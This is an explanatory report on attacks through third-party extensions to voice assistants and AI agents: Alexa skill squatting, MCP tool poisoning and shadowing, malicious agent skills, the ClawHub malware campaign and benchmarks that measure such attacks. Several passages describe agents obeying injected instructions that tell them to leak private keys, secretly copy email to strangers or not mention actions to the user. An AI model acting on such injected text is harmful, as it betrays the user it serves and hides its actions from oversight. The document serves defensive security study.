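# Malicious extensions and injected instructions in voice assistants and AI agents: attacks, defences and evidence

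## How voice assistants and agents load extensions

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, answers spoken requests. An AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, uses a language model to work through longer tasks in steps, reading files, running commands and calling other programs. Both start with a fixed set of abilities and gain more from extensions, which are add-ons that outside developers usually write. An extension might connect an assistant to a bank or a washing machine, or give an agent a procedure for filling in PDF forms.

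Anyone who uses an extension lets a stranger's code or text help handle their requests. How much harm that stranger could do depends largely on where the extension's code runs and whether a language model reads its text. Each of the main kinds of extension handles the request "add a meeting on Friday" differently.

### A voice skill

A voice skill is a third-party app for a voice assistant. Suppose a developer has published an Alexa skill called "team planner", and a user says, "Alexa, ask team planner to add a meeting on Friday." *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a command is processed. When the device detects the wake word, "Alexa", it captures the command and sends the audio to Amazon's cloud, where speech recognition turns it into text. The cloud software then looks for a trigger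 phrase (here "ask") and an invocation name, the spoken name under which the developer registered the skill.

The rest of the sentence has to match an intent, which is one action that the skill offers. The developer defines each intent together with sample utterances, which are sentence templates for the ways people might ask for that action. Amazon's cloud sends the request, with a timestamp and some information about the device, to a web service that the developer hosts. The developer's code adds the meeting and sends back a text reply, which the cloud converts to speech and the device plays.

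A skill's invocation name can differ from its title in the skill store, and the developer cannot change it after certification, according to Amazon's *Tips for choosing an invocation name for your Alexa custom skill*. The name matters because users do not have to install a skill before opening it. Until April 2017, they had to tell Alexa to enable a skill before opening it for the first time; Fortune (2017) reported the change that let them just say "open" and the name. Since then, saying a skill's name, or something the speech recogniser mistakes for it, has been enough to launch the skill.

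In this original design, the developer's code never runs on the user's device, and Alexa speaks the skill's reply without interpreting it as a command. A hostile skill can still lie to the user or store what the user says.

### An agent skill

An agent skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files that includes a separate document on filling in forms and a Python script that extracts the form fields.

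Loading happens in stages, and the website of the standard, Agent Skills, names them discovery, activation and execution. Take a user who has installed a meeting-scheduling skill:

1. When the agent starts, it copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.
2. The user types "add a meeting on Friday". The model compares the request with the descriptions and selects the scheduling skill. The agent then reads the whole of SKILL.md into the context window, meaning the text that the model has available as it produces its next output.
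3. The model follows the instructions. These might call for checking Friday's calendar for clashes, opening a second file on inviting guests, and running a bundled script that creates the entry.

Loading skills in stages lets an agent keep many skills at hand while holding only a line or two about each. But the agent then chooses a skill based on text written by the skill's author. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, write the choice as a function r(q, mᵢ), where q is the user's request and mᵢ is the name and description of skill i. The function returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. The language model computes r by judging the wording, with no table of verified names to check against. An author who wants a skill to run often can therefore word mᵢ to make its selection more likely.

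Usually only the output of the script in the third step enters the context window, not its source code. Anthropic presents this as a way to save context, since the agent can process a PDF without loading either the script or the document. Li and colleagues point out the drawback that the model receives a result without the code that produced it. On a personal computer, the script commonly runs with the user's privileges, so it can open any file the user can, including saved passwords and access keys. On another platform, the same script may run inside a sandbox.

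### An MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. Before it existed, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, so connecting ten applications to fifty tools takes about 60 implementations instead of 500 integrations.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. A calendar server might offer a tool for creating events, with a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields a call must contain, in this case a title, a date and a starting time. When a user asks the agent to "add a meeting on Friday", the model selects the tool and produces a call with the fields filled in. The agent's software sends the call to the server, which writes the event to the calendar and returns a result that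 goes into the model's context window.

Unlike with a voice skill, the user speaks no invocation name. The model receives a set of typed operations rather than the page of prose instructions an agent skill would give it. The server may run on a remote machine, as a voice skill's does, or on the user's own computer with the user's access. Typed fields give some protection because a date field, for example, can hold little other than a date. Li and colleagues call the resulting separation between instructions and data partial, which seems right because a tool's description and results are still text in the model's input.

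### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request, a skill's instructions, the result of a tool call and the body of an email as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them more weight than others, and models often ignore a stray command in a document. But this learned tendency can fail when the wording or the situation changes, and the model has no separate mechanism that prevents it from following a command in an email.

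Agent skills do not separate the developer's instructions from the data that the skill consumes. Both are natural language, and the model processes them in the same way. Li and colleagues compare this with a similar problem that databases once had and have largely solved. If a program builds a query by pasting a customer's typed name into a command, the customer can type something that the database executes. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command.

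Several kinds of attack exploit the gap, or exploit the trust that people place in extensions:

- Prompt injection is text or sound placed where a model will read it so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. *Example: a tool's description includes an order to send the user's files elsewhere.*
- Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model was asked to process. *Example: a calendar invitation from a stranger carries a hidden order, and the assistant acts on it while summarising the week.*
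- A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they chose to install. *Example: a thief takes over a popular skill's account and publishes a version that steals passwords.*

A malicious extension arrives through the supply chain. Once in place, it can attack with injected text, hostile code in its scripts, or both.

### Installing text that the agent is meant to obey

An agent should treat nothing in an email as an order. That rule is clear, though engineers may struggle to make a model follow it. The same rule can't apply to an agent skill, because its author writes SKILL.md for the agent to follow, and an agent that ignored the file would be useless. Honest and dishonest skills alike may tell the agent to read certain files, run a script and send the output to a web address. They differ in whether those actions serve the user, which nobody can determine from the form of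 the text.

Li and colleagues argue that the framework places an activated skill at operator level, the rank of the business or developer who sets the agent up, above ordinary user messages. This probably doesn't describe every model. In Anthropic's description, only the skill's name and description go into the system prompt, and the agent reads the body from a file later. Li and colleagues add that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and a user. The security argument still holds, because nothing marks a skill's instructions as untrusted and the agent loads them in order to follow them.

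Consent adds to the difficulty because users grant a skill more than they knowingly approve. A user who installs a skill approves roughly the actions declared in its description and header. According to Li and colleagues, however, the user grants it every action open to the agent, such as changing files, contacting websites and starting programs. The scheduling skill might declare that it reads and edits the calendar, but the user would also be granting it access to their email archive. The format does not require the software that runs a skill to limit it to the declared actions, although some products restrict the agent's actions in other ways. The approval also remains in force after the session ends and after the author changes the skill's text.

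Anthropic's launch post recommended installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, starting by reading the bundled files. This advice is sensible for a folder of four files from a colleague, but harder to follow in a public registry, where users are often looking for a skill so they don't have to work out the procedure themselves.

### From Alexa skills to ClawHub

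Amazon and Google built the first large extension stores for voice assistants. The Amazon Echo speaker went on sale in 2015. In 2016, Google announced its counterpart to Alexa skills, later called Conversational Actions. By November 2017, Alexa had 23,758 skills and Google Assistant had 1,001, according to Zhang and colleagues, who measured growth of 8% and 42% respectively over a 45-day period. Alexa's catalogue had reached 160,000 skills by about March 2025, according to Lowpass' *Amazon’s Alexa+ plans worry voice developers*. Google closed Conversational Actions on June 13, 2023.

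Extensions for language models began in earnest with ChatGPT plugins in 2023. Each plugin came with a typed list of the operations it offered, and its code ran on the provider's server. OpenAI reviewed plugins with automated and human checks before listing them. Li and colleagues treat this design as the most secure and compare later designs against it. It was also the least used design. Writing a plugin took programming skill, and the format could not express long procedures. OpenAI shut the system down on April 9, 2024.

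MCP followed in November 2024, without the compulsory review. Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By December 20, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex (Willison, 2025). Several dozen products now support the format. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and direct through chat apps, became popular in early 2026. Its users find skills in a public registry, ClawHub, where attackers were publishing malicious skills by February.

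Each step made extensions easier to write and more flexible, but also removed some restriction on what an author could do, as the table shows. The Alexa entries follow Zhang and colleagues, and the others follow Li and colleagues.

| | Original Alexa skill | ChatGPT plugin | MCP server | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Usually its spoken name | A model's call, after the user enables it | A model's choice of tool | A match between task and description |
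| What the author supplies | Intents and sample sentences | Typed operations | Typed tools with descriptions | Free-form instructions, optional scripts |
| Where its code runs | Developer's server | Provider's server | Remote server or user's machine | Wherever the agent runs, often the user's machine |
| Review before listing | Certification by Amazon | Compulsory | None compulsory | None compulsory in the major community marketplaces |

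Agent skills have outgrown the voice stores in about a year. A January 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues scanned 42,447 skills. Writing after July 2026, Li and colleagues put the number of packages in community marketplaces in the hundreds of thousands. Some are presumably copies, since skills spread between repositories, so there are likely fewer distinct skills. MCP servers are harder to count because users typically install them straight from source-code repositories and no single store has to list them.

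### What Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri accept in late 2026

The makers of the large voice assistants have rebuilt them around language models. Amazon and Apple are testing new extension systems with developers, while Google has not replaced the one it closed.

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 with three new developer kits. It has since reorganised them, and in July 2026 it adopted MCP. Under the plan in Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), a company brings its existing MCP server, and Amazon's software inspects the server and generates a package that developers can try in a simulator. The first brands Amazon named include Canva, Priceline and Lyft. A separate kit provides ready-made interfaces for common services such as restaurant bookings and food orders. As of November 2026, Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* limited the system to "select partners". The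 older voice skills are still available, and Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* directs customers to them through the Alexa+ Store, under the label "Original Alexa Skills".

Users also need not name a brand to start one of the new add-ons. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons* describes a user asking for Thai restaurants that deliver. Alexa+ searches for add-ons that can handle the request and sends it to them. This is much closer to how an agent selects a skill than to the old invocation name, and it moves the decision about whom to trust from the user to the assistant. An add-on can link to the customer's account with the service and ask for permissions such as location or email access. Amazon is also adding checkout with the payment method saved in the customer's Amazon account, so a wrong choice by the assistant could cost the customer money.

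Google's current assistant for speakers and displays, Gemini for Home, is still in early access. *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists built-in features and linked services, including ones for calendars, communication, media and notes, but no store of third-party voice apps. Gemini handles calendar requests itself; one of Google's examples is adding a dentist appointment for next Monday. Google ended the "talk to" apps in 2023 but exempted smart-home and media connections, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. It now offers outside companies programming interfaces for building Gemini features and home devices into their own services, as described in *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home*. A stranger therefore has little chance of publishing a voice skill to a Google speaker, and would find it much easier to send the speaker's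 owner a calendar invitation.

Apple announced its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. Outside developers connect their apps through App Intents, a framework in which an app declares actions that Siri can carry out. On November 3 Apple released a preview that lets developers define custom actions and "app skills", which combine several actions in a single request. An app skill is part of an ordinary app, not a SKILL.md folder. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the public cannot use the integrations yet and that App Store submissions open in spring 2027.

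Siri already takes in a lot of text that its user did not write, so an attacker can try to reach it through that text before the App Store opens. According to Apple (2026), Siri draws on messages, emails, whatever is on the screen, and the contents of third-party apps whose developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search index. Siri can also act across apps, for example by drafting an email or sharing photos.

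## Listing the ways an extension can attack

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and which parts of it they can access. Anyone securing a platform needs one early, because it is hard to judge a defence without knowing which attack it should stop.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable starting point for agent skills. Its attacker publishes a skill and waits for strangers to install it. The attacker wants to steal data, take control of the agent or keep access to the user's machine, and can hide hostile material in the skill's scripts or in SKILL.md. The paper excludes honest mistakes and attacks on the language model itself. Excluding mistakes makes sense in a study of attackers, but a platform probably shouldn't do the same, since a careless skill that leaks a password harms its user about as much as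 a hostile one does.

An analyst can apply this by writing two lists for a single extension. For the meeting-scheduling skill described earlier, running on an ordinary laptop, the first list contains everything the skill could reach: the calendar, but also the email archive, saved passwords and the agent's own settings. The second contains what the skill's author controls, which is the header, the instructions, the scripts and any other program the skill asks the user to install. The analyst then considers every pairing of items from the two lists. A script that reads the passwords is an obvious attack. A script that changes the agent's settings, and so keeps working after the user stops using the skill, is easier to overlook.

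Many of the pairings don't apply to a voice skill, because its code stays on the developer's server. For an MCP server, the second list should also include the tool descriptions.

### A scheme with 108 combinations

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger grid of this kind for agent skills. It represents a skill as S = (M, C), where M is the document SKILL.md and C = {c₁, …, cₙ} is the set of scripts. The grid classifies each attack by its vector (the part of the skill that carries it), its behaviour (the harm it does) and its insertion strategy (how the attacker fits the hostile part into an otherwise normal skill).

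- Code injection puts hostile code in a script, or in a block of code inside SKILL.md. *Example: a skill advertised as a calculator contains a script that gives an outsider a command line on the user's computer.*
- Prompt injection puts hostile instructions in the text of SKILL.md. *Example: an email skill directs the agent to copy every message to a stranger and not to mention it.*
- A mixed attack splits the work. *Example: the text of a scheduling skill has the agent save a "team settings" file from a website, and a script later runs what the file contains.*

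The calculator and the email skill are real, but the scheduling skill is invented. Guo and colleagues found that a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, had nearly the same code as the calculator but a different address for the attacker's server. In a mixed attack, neither half has to look harmful by itself, since downloading a settings file and loading one are both ordinary for a program.

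Nine of the 15 behaviours are familiar from other malware: stealing files, stealing credentials, running code from a remote server, installing malware, surviving a restart, opening a remote command line, encrypting files for ransom, using up the machine's resources (for example to mine cryptocurrency) and gaining extra privileges. The other six target the agent: replacing its role, switching off its safety rules, overriding its earlier instructions, extracting its system prompt, redirecting its goal and slanting what it writes. Injected text can produce all 15, because an agent that obeys it can also run commands. In this scheme, code and mixed attacks cover only the first nine.

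| Vector | Behaviours | Insertion strategies | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 9 | 4: a new script, a new function in an existing script, code inside an existing function, a code block in SKILL.md | 36 |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 3: a whole skill built around the hostile purpose, one to three added sentences, concealed text | 45 |
| Mixed | 9 | 3: the text has the agent prepare a download, a settings file or fetched content, and a script uses it | 27 |

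The scheme helps a team check whether any of its defences would detect each combination, but it has gaps. Guo and colleagues mention the skill's header as a place for abuse of identity and permissions, but they don't make it a vector, so the grid has no place for a description written to get the skill selected. The scheme also treats each skill alone, although an agent often has many extensions loaded at once.

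### Poisoned tool descriptions

The effect of one extension on another is clearest with MCP. The security company Invariant Labs described an attack it named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* of April 1, 2025. The model receives a tool's full description, while the user typically sees a shortened version or only the tool's name. A hostile server can therefore put instructions in the description that reach the model without the user seeing them.

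Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers and had a third field for a note. In the tool's description, they instructed the agent to read a settings file and a private key used for logging in to other machines, and to copy both into the note. They also told it to explain the arithmetic at length to distract the user. The agent complied. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call, but even the expanded view didn't show the whole note, so the user couldn't see that the key was leaving the machine. Typed fields gave no protection here because the attacker chose the fields and included one that could hold any text.

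In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a hostile server with the adding tool. In the adding tool's description, they claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the email to the attacker. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it worked without the hostile tool having to run. Willison also singled out the danger of a malicious server interfering with calls to a trusted one.

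A threat model has to consider extensions in combination. A server whose only tool adds numbers can influence every other tool loaded with it, so reviewing that server alone would not show what it could do on a particular user's machine. The server can also change its description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs demonstrated these attacks on one client in early 2025 and gave no success rates, so the experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work against a current agent.

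### How reliably each kind of attack works

Guo and colleagues did measure something close to reliability, by building and running skills for all 108 combinations. A language model altered to stop refusing harmful requests wrote each malicious skill. It was given examples of real malicious packages or known prompt injections, along with a harmless skill to use as the disguise. A second program installed the malicious skill in a sandbox with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.

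The program recorded the files, processes and network connections that followed. A skill passed if the record contained an expected sign of the attack, or if a second language model judged with a confidence of at least 0.7 that the intended behaviour had occurred. A failed skill was rewritten up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed (85.6%). The pass rate was 94.5% for code injection, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for prompt injection. Within prompt injection, it was 89.7% for skills built entirely around the hostile purpose and 62.5% for text concealed in comments or invisible characters. Hiding an instruction from people seems to make the agent less likely to act on it.

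These are not attack success rates, because a prompt-injection skill also passed if the agent recognised the hostile instruction and refused it. Guo and colleagues counted refusals because they wanted to know whether the skill was truly malicious. OpenCode's agent therefore obeyed at most 75.8% of the prompt injections, but the overall figures do not show the exact share. The comparison between vectors is more reliable, because prompt injection came last even though counting refusals could only have raised its pass rate.

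An attacker has a practical reason to prefer code to malicious instructions. A script does the same thing each time it runs, but whether a model follows an instruction depends on what else is in its input.

### The ClawHub campaign

The largest known wave of malicious skills used a simpler method. ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, let anyone publish a skill if their account on the code-hosting site GitHub was at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to January 27, 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

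OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that attackers had published 28 malicious skills by January 29. A much larger wave began on January 31. By February 2, OpenSourceMalware had counted 386 skills in it and attributed 354 of them to a single account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* identifies Paul McCarty as the researcher behind the count. The counts for the two waves may overlap, because the breakdown of the 386 includes accounts active in the first wave. An early government notice, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), put the total for January 27 to February 1 at more than 230.

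Nearly all these skills used the same trick. A page of professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, described a useful tool such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a summariser of YouTube videos. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the page listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users were told to download and run a file, and Mac users to paste a command into the terminal. On a Mac, the supposed helper was a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

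The attackers did not exploit a software flaw. OpenSourceMalware found many of the commands in plain view in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. The trick probably worked because people who run agents are used to installing odd components to get a tool working.

Koi, a security company, disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes Koi's audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to the campaign. The other six included a Polymarket search tool with a backdoor deep in its working code and a weather skill that sent the agent's stored access keys to an outside address.

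Four days later, Antiy CERT reported that it had searched the registry's history and found 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Two of those accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the packages, or 90%. This total is consistent with Koi's lower one because Antiy CERT included packages that had since been removed from the registry. Attackers also inflated every count by uploading the same skill many times; OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of one "auto-updater". On February 16, Koi raised its count to 824, by which time ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills.

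It is much less clear how many people the campaign harmed. OpenSourceMalware put downloads from the most active account at almost 7,000 in early February, and Antiy CERT counted 14,285 downloads of 60 packages from another account. A download doesn't mean that anyone followed the fake installation steps. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Other reports on the campaign offer no support for numbers that large, so Tencent's figures are best treated as unconfirmed.

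Tencent describes the 12 accounts as compromised, and PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, thinks some may have originally belonged to other people. If so, a rule based on account age would have done little against them.

The attackers adapted after the first removals. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 packages that pointed to an outside website for the fake installation steps. PolySwarm reports that attackers also posted similar lures as comments on skill pages. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them used the old prerequisite trick with a new server.

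Two other extensions made money without stealing passwords. One posed as a financial adviser and, before answering any question, had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The agent then recommended them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other extension directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before outside buyers arrived. A threat model built around malware would probably miss both, because they used the agent's ordinary abilities and the harm was that the agent served the publisher or operator instead of its user.

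### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills

ClawHub during an attack does not represent all registries. Liu and colleagues studied two others, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills from public GitHub repositories. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in three stages.

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or running code fetched from a website. Fixed rules checked the scripts, and a language model helped check SKILL.md. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.
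2. They ran every candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its files, system calls and network traffic. Each skill ran several times with different inputs, under a limit of 60 seconds. In 762 cases at least one warning sign appeared, such as a fake key leaving the machine or a connection that the documentation didn't mention.
3. Two researchers separately read the code and logs of all 762. They called a skill malicious only if both rated it at least "probable", and they agreed in 94.5% of cases. This confirmed 157.

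Most of the 605 skills that failed the last stage were legitimate tools that look suspicious, such as password managers and network security testing programs. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious.

Liu and colleagues also report a precision of 99.6%, which is less impressive than it sounds because their test left out legitimate tools that look suspicious, the ones most likely to cause false alarms. They tested 150 of their own confirmed malicious skills and 150 harmless ones drawn from skills that the first stage had never flagged.

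A typical confirmed malicious skill combined several techniques, with an average of 4.03 harmful elements. Of the 632 elements, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. The skills with the most harmful elements often had dull names, so names didn't reliably show which skills were dangerous. One attacker copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly and added three lines that had the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files.

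Liu and colleagues describe two types of attacker. Data Thieves run code from a remote server, usually to collect credentials and send them out; 110 skills (70.1%) fit this description. Agent Hijackers override the agent's instructions. Sixteen skills (10.2%) did this, including the email skill that secretly copied messages to a stranger and one that forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Only eight skills did both, far fewer than chance would predict. The rest fit neither type, including a few that attacked the agent's own software, for example by routing all its requests to the language model through the attacker's server.

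The statistics behind this division are weaker than they look, because the test treats the skills as independent cases although a single actor published 85 of the 157 (54.1%). This person or group built all 85 from one template with 26 identical lines, and each imitates a different brand. The published counts imply that at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from this actor. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers prefer each method. The two types are still useful for planning defences, because monitoring a program's behaviour may catch a Data Thief and miss an Agent Hijacker.

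The total of 157 is also a minimum. Liu and colleagues examined a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. In 93.2% of that sample, they found conditional triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, for instance because they required a certain date or kind of machine. If the sample is representative, about 3,850 more skills contain such triggers, or roughly 4% of the collection. Liu and colleagues treat these only as potential threats, but the true rate of malicious skills in the collection could be many times the confirmed rate.

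### What 703 malicious skills did

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Two researchers checked each one by hand. A fake prerequisite appeared in 607 of them (86.3%). Two accounts had published 569 (81%), and 247 targeted cryptocurrency.

This is probably the ClawHavoc campaign again, in another collection. The fake helper program often has the same name, and the same pattern of two dominant accounts appears in both collections. Guo and colleagues' search method would also have increased the concentration, because they started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for other skills by the same accounts. That works well for finding more of a known campaign but poorly for finding an unknown one. The 703 skills show what the known attackers did and shouldn't be read as a sample of everything on the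 registry.

Code and text are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as nearly absent from these skills, yet the example they use to introduce it is a fake prerequisite, in which SKILL.md directs the agent to download and run a program. The same trick can count as code injection if the command sits in a code block, or as prompt injection if the classification focuses on how the agent is persuaded. This may be why Liu and colleagues found most harmful material in SKILL.md while Guo and colleagues classed most of their skills as code injection. In a threat model, it seems safer to record separately where the hostile step is written, who carries it out and what it does.

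Only 12 of the 703 (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals, identity or session instead of the computer. Guo and colleagues describe a skill, presented as a tool for setting up new projects, that added an entry to the agent's settings. From then on, each new session began by fetching and running code from the attacker's server, even if the user never opened the skill again. Ordinary malware similarly adds itself to the programs that start with the computer, but this entry was in the agent's own configuration, so a tool that checks only the operating system's startup list wouldn't find it.

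### Why published rates differ so much

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from 0.16% to 26.1%. The highest comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the scan of 42,447 skills mentioned earlier. It drew on the same two registries as the later 157-skill study and shares some of its researchers. The researchers removed duplicates and filtered the rest, then counted how many of the remaining 31,132 skills had potentially risky patterns, whether an attacker or a careless developer had put them there.

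The choice of definition can move the rate this far even within one study. *Context Matters* (2026) compared scanners on skills from the registry Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills. Among the 27,111 skills that all five scanners had analysed, all five flagged 33, or 0.12%.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a skill author's apparent intent from what the skill could do. They used a language model to score 6,309 skills for signs of malice. About one in twenty scored high enough to count as suspicious or malicious, but seven in ten of all the skills had at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or reading files. A study that treats such abilities as warning signs will therefore flag a large share of honest skills.

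*ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub, a far lower rate than Koi found on a registry of similar size. The date of the snapshot may explain part of the gap, since one account added hundreds of skills within days.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour seen in a sandbox and confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
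| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub, early 2026 | "Likely malicious" in an audit | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 of middling popularity from ClawHub and skillsmp, July–August 2026 | Malice score above a threshold | About 5% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, around February 1, 2026 | Malicious in an audit during the campaign | 11.9% |
| *Context Matters* | Skills.sh, published March 2026 | A flag from at least one scanner | 19.3% |
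| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two GitHub indexes, published January 2026 | A risky pattern, intended or not | 26.1% |

Human review narrows the range but doesn't settle every case. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and manually reviewed 359 of the flagged skills. Reviewers judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were security-testing tools, which can be legitimate or not depending on who uses them, and reviewers still disagreed about the other 121 after independent review. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) manually identified 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but that count is incomplete because the researchers ran out of time to review everything their tools had flagged.

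A rate also goes out of date quickly. Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub more than doubled in the first half of February, but the rate fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry nearly quadrupled in size. An operator who tracked only the rate would have seen an improvement while the number of malicious skills was rising.

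## Checking names and publishers

Many attacks work only if a user ends up with an extension they didn't mean to choose. A platform can make these attacks harder by checking whether a new extension's name is too similar to an existing one, and whether its publisher is who they claim to be. How much these checks help depends on whether the confusion starts with a spoken name, a typed name or a description that a model reads.

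### Misheard names

A voice assistant picks a skill from a spoken name, so an attacker can exploit any name that the assistant regularly mishears. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) measured how consistently Alexa misheard words. They used recordings of 60 people from six dialect regions of the United States, each reading the same 188 single words. Alexa didn't provide transcripts, but it passed a user's words as text to whichever skill was open, so the researchers built a skill that returned this text to them. They then submitted each recording 50 times.

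Alexa got 68.9% of the 572,319 transcriptions right. Everyday accuracy was probably better, because single words are harder to recognise without a sentence around them. For each word, the researchers calculated how often Alexa got it wrong and what share of those errors went to the most common wrong answer. An error counted as systematic if both figures were above 50%. Alexa always misheard "boil", for example, and 94.3% of the errors were "Boyle". Twenty-four of the 188 words (12.8%) had systematic errors. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes this figure as a share of errors rather than words, and gives it as 12.7%.

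Homophones, such as "sail" and "sale", explained eight of the 24. In ten others, Alexa got one phoneme (a unit of sound) wrong, as when it heard "wet" as "what".

An attacker can exploit such an error by registering the mistranscribed word as a skill name. If Alexa transcribes "coal" as "call", a user who asks for a skill named Coal may get one named Call. Kumar and colleagues tested 27 pairs like this in Amazon's developer environment, where no customer could open the skills. They used half of the speakers to find the errors and recordings of the other half to test the attacks. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, more than half the time for 18, and every time for three. The attack never worked for Boil and Boyle, so a predictable transcription error doesn't guarantee success.

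An attacker can predict some of Alexa's errors without recordings of every word. If Alexa transcribes "luck" as "lock", it may also transcribe "duck" as "dock". Kumar and colleagues predicted errors for 12,869 new words this way and were right about 3,606 of them (28%). They also found 381 pairs of confusable names already in the Alexa store. One reviewer of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, complained of hearing facts about fish, presumably from another skill, "Fish Geek". The researchers had no clear evidence that anyone had created these pairs on purpose.

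Some errors mostly affected one group of speakers. A request for "Fade" opened "Feed" 59% of the time for people from the Mid-Atlantic region, compared with 14.7% overall. A reviewer who tests a new name only in their own voice could easily miss an attack that exploits such an error.

In a later magazine article, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) reported that Alexa selected a skill called "Am X" over the real "Amex" skill in every case. The false skill could then show the user a copy of the American Express login page.

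### Longer names that win the match

Zhang and colleagues found a second weakness, which didn't require Alexa to mishear the user. When several invocation names matched a request, Alexa and Google Assistant chose the longest. An attacker could therefore give a skill a popular skill's name plus a word that people naturally say. In a survey of 105 Echo owners, 64% said they would use "open Sleep Sounds please", which would open a skill named "sleep sounds please" if one existed.

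The researchers tested both kinds of squatting in the platforms' test modes. For similar-sounding names, they sampled 100 skills from each store, played the names to a speaker and registered attack skills under the wrong names the assistant heard. For longer names, they picked ten target skills per platform.

| Test | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Names always misheard, Amazon's synthetic voice | 17 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
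| Attack skills opened using those names | 10 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Names always misheard, Google's synthetic voice | 17 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Attack skills opened using those names | 12 of 17 | 2 of 4 |
| Names misheard, average for five human speakers | 31 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Target's name followed by "please" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Target's name after "my" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Target's name after "the" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
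| Target's name followed by "app" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Google appeared to filter out names containing some of these extra words, but misspelled versions of "my" and "please" got past the filter in all ten cases.

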